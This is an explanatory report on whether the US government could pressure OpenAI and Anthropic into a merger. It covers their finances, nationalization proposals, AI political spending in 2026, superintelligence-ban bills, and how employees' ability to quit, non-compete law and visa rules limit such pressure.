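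A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at this year's burn rate of $45 billion, which is already more than OpenAI had planned. If the rate doubled, the money would last about 17 months.

Some of the available capital comes from foreign governments, which gives Washington some influence over it. In a 2025 message to staff that WIRED published, Amodei wrote that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it.

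The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can review even a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology if the foreign investor gets a board seat or access to technical information. The president can then order the investor to sell. In 2023 the committee reportedly made a Saudi Aramco venture fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip startup that Sam Altman had backed.

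An official could use this power to damage a lab's fundraising, though it is a clumsy way to get a merger. Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq, where others would buy any shares a Gulf fund had to sell. Losing such an investor would hurt OpenAI more, because it is already having trouble finding buyers for its shares.

Bad news about one lab can also lower the share prices of companies that supply the whole industry. On the day of the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12 percent. Nvidia fell 8 percent, though its chief executive's testimony to the Senate the day before had also worried investors.

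### If the government became the rescuer

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI data centers. She soon retracted the remark, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. A government that kept to this position would let the number of labs fall without pressing anyone to merge.

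In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call for the government to step in, starting from the economics. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models are similar enough that no lab can charge much more than the others, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. So the labs may never earn a return for shareholders, even though many people find their products useful.

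If investors reached that conclusion and the companies collapsed, Schneier and Sanders would have the government turn them into public agencies. Congress would oversee the research and product work, as it oversees the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or power utilities, under strict price rules. Executives and investors would get no payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. The two labs would also stop repeating each other's training runs, so the plan would consolidate them in practice even if they remained separate agencies.

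Three months later, investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares. That makes the crash look further away, at least for Anthropic, though it doesn't refute an argument about what to do after one. The point about competition has held up better. Google's Neon model was taking market share within days of its late-November release, Forlini reported, and customers liked Ergo, Amazon's first open model.

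Salaries are a more serious difficulty. Schneier and Sanders accept that staff unhappy with civil service pay could leave, but the staff are much of what the public would be rescuing. The engineer writing as jhallard had already made the same objection to nationalizing a lab by force.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government shouldn't wait for a collapse to take over AI developers. He bases his case on who should hold power over a dangerous technology, and he would give the owners nothing. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, but its requisition power lapsed long ago, and even under a new law the government would have to pay for what it took.

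The government would owe shareholders much less after a crash. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took 79.9 percent of the company. AIG's largest shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge found that the Fed had no legal authority to take the shares, but awarded no damages because the shareholders would have lost nearly everything in a bankruptcy. An appeals court later ruled that they couldn't bring the claim. Anthropic's shareholders, who now make the company expensive to coerce, would have little protection in a rescue.

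Officials also pressed a company to complete a merger during the 2008 financial crisis. That December, Bank of America's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, considered backing out of an agreement to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch after Merrill's losses grew. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson warned him that regulators could remove Bank of America's management and board if he did. Lewis completed the purchase, and the government invested another $20 billion in Bank of America.

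Nobody can threaten Altman or Amodei that way, because no federal regulator can dismiss an AI lab's management. But if two labs asked for public money, officials could refuse to pay for separate rescues and tell the labs to merge first. They would have that leverage only if no cloud company was willing to buy the labs, which would probably take a crash severe enough to hurt Amazon, Google and Microsoft too.

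### Two camps of political donors

The labs spend fairly little on ordinary lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal disclosures for 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively the year before. Meta reported about $26 million. Anthropic's spending rose to about $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, when its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head.

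Far more money went into elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came mainly from two networks that disagree about regulation.

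The political committee Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its largest donors also include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, so the committee is connected to OpenAI but does not belong to the company.

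Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has ties to three super PACs, and its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Both networks support Republicans and Democrats through separate committees.

They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Bores was running in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, 42 percent of their primary spending, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept analysis by Sledge (2026). Stan's figures are slightly higher. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

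After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

The contested races went badly. The table combines Stan's figures with those in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

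| Race | Group and position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
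| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |

The network that Anthropic supports succeeded in Colorado. But Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that in most of the November races, the AI money went to Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. So the results are weak evidence that the ads themselves did harm. In South Carolina, however, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

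Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose heavy spending in 2024 made many members of Congress afraid to oppose it. The industry's reputation for political power rested partly on backing likely winners. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the main crypto network in 2026 won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

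Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that this kind of political spending doesn't work for AI. Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him, although he lost the primary the day after the article was published. Few voters care much about crypto rules, so a politician who gives way to the industry loses few votes. Many more have an opinion about AI, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the November elections.

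Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their political spending across the first 35 elections. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### The bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objected that the ban would reach models already in use.

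Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That version would still seriously threaten Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company treats AI self-improvement as its core business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it.

President Trump could veto either bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which the Democrats don't have. Until at least January 2029, his veto power probably protects the labs from a ban more than their donors' political spending does.

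The proposed department could matter more for mergers than the ban itself. If Congress let it license large training runs, every lab would need a license that no one else in the country could grant. The Commerce Department has come close to that power only through temporary letters.

Some of Anthropic's political efforts would increase the government's power over it. The company has promoted a draft bill that would let regulators block the release of models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold normally decides when a special rule applies, and smaller harms would remain subject to ordinary law, though Ackerman took it as permission to harm up to 50 people.

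### Access to the White House

OpenAI has had much better relations with the Trump administration than Anthropic has. Altman stood beside Trump at the White House in January 2025 to announce the Stargate data center project, and the Brockmans gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting the president. When Hegseth shut Anthropic out of military work in February 2026, OpenAI within hours had an agreement to replace it.

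Anthropic also tried to build connections. In mid-February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Two weeks later, in the post that banned its products from federal agencies, Trump called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The $20 million for Public First, which Anthropic had announced the day before Liddell's appointment, may have annoyed the White House more than he could calm it.

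Political access did not exempt OpenAI from pressure, as the restricted release of GPT-5.6 showed. Access can also be short-lived. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, but the two had fallen out by June 2025.

The industry as a whole has won little in Congress with its political spending. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The network has not secured the national rulebook it wants, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 even though its co-author lost his primary. State politicians have also resisted the White House. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that a Utah legislator won his primary in June after the administration pressed him to drop an AI bill.

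OpenAI's connections probably helped it and hurt Anthropic in February, though OpenAI was also willing to sign the terms that Anthropic had refused. If an administration wanted to combine the two labs, this kind of influence would be more likely to determine which one took over the other than to prevent the merger, and the favored lab might even suggest merging.

The other lab would have allies in Congress. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees, which can call officials to testify and demand their letters and messages. An official who only hinted at a merger without putting anything in writing might then have to explain the hint under oath.

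## Employees who can leave: OpenAI in 2023 and the protests of 2026

Founders with enough votes can refuse a merger, and researchers can make one nearly worthless by quitting. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took Sam Altman back within five days of firing him. During the same crisis OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed merging. In 2026 hundreds of employees at several labs protested against military contracts, with much less success.

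### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and several senior researchers resigned the same day.

By the next morning Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. It was also prepared to buy out the OpenAI shares of staff who moved, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. This would have cost an estimated $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee. Gulf News attributed the $25 billion estimate to an OpenAI co-founder, while The American Bazaar attributed it to Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he had also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or xAI, Courthouse News reported.

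By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to remove Altman. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, with a mostly new board.

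The board had the legal power to fire its chief executive, but only 23 employees would have remained if everyone who threatened to leave had gone. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove Altman, later testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The staff could have carried on with much the same work at Microsoft, which had the chips and a license to OpenAI's technology.

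The letter doesn't show that employees would have fought as hard over a merger. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's firing put that sale at risk. Toner has also alleged that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. The employees were threatening to join a much larger company, which would have reduced the number of independent labs by one.

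Sutskever disclosed the merger talks with Anthropic in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", and the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles". He also said Toner had suggested the merger, which she disputed, Marketing AI Institute reported. If the two boards had agreed that weekend, Amodei would have taken over a company whose staff were signing up to leave.

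### What a merger can't transfer

The buyer in a merger gets the model weights, code, patents and data center contracts. It also takes over the employment contracts, but any employee can resign.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes leaving unusually easy. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession, including most non-compete agreements. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Since 2024, the state has also voided such agreements signed elsewhere and let employees sue companies that try to enforce them.

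California bans most noncompete agreements, but someone who sells an ownership interest in a business can promise the buyer not to compete with it. A merger agreement could therefore bind the founders, though it is less clear whether it could bind a researcher with $50 million in shares. In 1984 a California appeals court refused to apply this exception to a doctor whose employer, a hair-transplant company, had sold him shares mainly to stop him from competing.

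Employees who leave can't legally take trade secrets with them. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project for a startup that Uber bought, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. But California courts won't stop someone from taking a new job merely because they are bound to remember things from the old one.

The labs can't lawfully keep staff by agreeing not to hire from each other. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and other technology companies for promising not to recruit one another's engineers. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the engineers. A merger would have a similar effect lawfully, because one employer would replace two that had been bidding for the same people. Under federal merger guidelines, officials consider competition for workers, so the effect on researchers'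 pay could become a reason to oppose the deal.

Employees who leave can also start rival companies. Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 and then helped found Anthropic, which is now worth more than OpenAI.

Google DeepMind can more easily stop some of its employees from joining rivals, because it is based in London and English law allows reasonable non-competes. It has reportedly paid some of its British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year.

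### The letters and resignations of 2026

When the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, staff at its rivals Google and OpenAI responded with a joint letter urging both of their companies to "stand together" and refuse the same demands. On February 27, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10.

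OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement anyway. Nearly 100 of its employees had signed the letter within hours of the announcement, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. That was about 2 percent of a workforce that had grown to roughly 4,500. Altman later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company tightened the wording on surveillance. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so employee pressure alone can't explain the company's response.

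Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the military agreement. OpenAI responded that she had not run all of its robotics work and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, hours after the company sued. The Decoder reported that they included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and that more than 100 of Google's AI staff had already asked him to adopt Anthropic's two limits.

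Protest at Google did not change the contract. In April the company agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 560 employees had signed a letter against the deal, according to press reports that month. By early May the number was around 1,000, or about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's staff, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

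Several people then left:

- Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to stop the deal. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes proposing a set of contract limits that Google never evaluated.
- A Google director resigned in June, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.
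- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on AI for electrical grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract. She resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.
- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*.

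Google replied that it reviews its government contracts under its AI principles and has safe channels for employees' concerns.

A similar protest had worked in 2018. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Laura Nolan, who was among those who resigned, told Fortune that layoffs have since weakened employees' position and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier, as its treatment of Anthropic had shown.

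Researchers have had more influence over the labs' politics. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Two months later, Amodei and Altman were both calling for something similar. According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. OpenAI also backed bills on AI transparency in Illinois and independent audits in California, though it attributed its positions to the rapid progress of its own technology.

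Staff therefore got their way mostly when no government was pushing hard against them. If officials pressed for a merger, staff who objected would face that pressure. But a merger would also affect every employee's job, boss and shares, as Altman's firing did, so the reaction would probably be stronger than the one to Google's contract. Curi thought that any deal the labs make with the administration or one another "will also have to pass muster with their top scientists".

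Employers can push back too. On October 1, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

### Where would they go?

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. If two of the five leading American labs merged, unhappy researchers could choose among the other three. If all five merged, no one else in the United States would be training models at the same level.

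Microsoft could still hire OpenAI's staff, since its license to the technology runs until 2032, but the offer would cost far more. The 2023 offer would have cost an estimated $25 billion, about 29 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation, and the same percentage of its November 2026 valuation is about $360 billion. Smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, could hire some of those who left but could give them far fewer chips. The government could also steer chips to the merged project, and if the project were classified, people who left it could not use what they had learned there.

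Researchers who object to military work already have this problem. 王 reported that Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle and Nvidia have signed agreements similar to Google's and OpenAI's.

A government still couldn't make employees work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and Congress has been wary of using the military draft to get around it. In May 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railroad workers into the army. The House approved within hours, but the strike ended and the Senate refused. Many leading researchers could also afford to stop working, since the best-paid received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

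### Visas and foreign-born researchers

Visa rules make it harder for some researchers to quit. None of the labs publishes what share of its staff were born abroad, but MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, estimated the share nationally from papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers who worked at US institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. So more than 60 percent had probably come from abroad, although many have since become citizens or permanent residents.

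| Status | What happens to a researcher who quits |
|---|---|
| H-1B visa for skilled workers | Has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, and can start once that employer files a petition |
| O-1 visa for extraordinary ability | Has up to 60 days too, but must wait for approval before starting |
| Permanent residence | Can work for anyone |

Recent visa changes have mostly affected new arrivals. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, at first for one year. The payment did not apply to workers already in the country who changed employers. Since early 2026 the lottery for the 85,000 new H-1B places each year has favored higher-paid jobs, which helps AI labs compete with other employers.

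While there are several labs, a good researcher on an H-1B can usually find another sponsor within 60 days. If the labs merged, the same person might have to leave the field or the country. Officials could also delay petitions from a lab that refused to merge and quickly approve those from a lab that agreed. Lawsuits would offer limited protection. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), which concerned a marriage-based petition, the Supreme Court ruled that courts can't review the government's discretionary decision to revoke an approved immigrant petition. Employers' green card petitions for workers fall under the same law.

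But this pressure could easily backfire. A researcher who lost a visa could go to Mistral in Paris, to DeepMind's London office, or to a Chinese lab, which Washington would like least. Export controls or clearance rules might shut most noncitizens out of a merged project anyway.

### Could AI agents replace the people who leave?

The labs increasingly use AI agents to write code and run experiments. If agents could do most of the research, a merged company would lose less when its staff quit. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already reducing headcount across the industry and making protests like the one in 2018 harder.

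The labs' hiring, however, suggests that they don't expect to replace their employees soon. OpenAI has almost six times as many employees as it had during the 2023 crisis. According to Curi, the best researchers remain in very short supply, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep these researchers. A company that expected to replace them within months would have little reason to make such concessions.

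Agents also need computing power. A few dozen researchers with enough chips might now rebuild a model that once took hundreds of people to develop, which would make a small walkout more dangerous to a merged company. But researchers who left without access to chips would lose the use of their agents.
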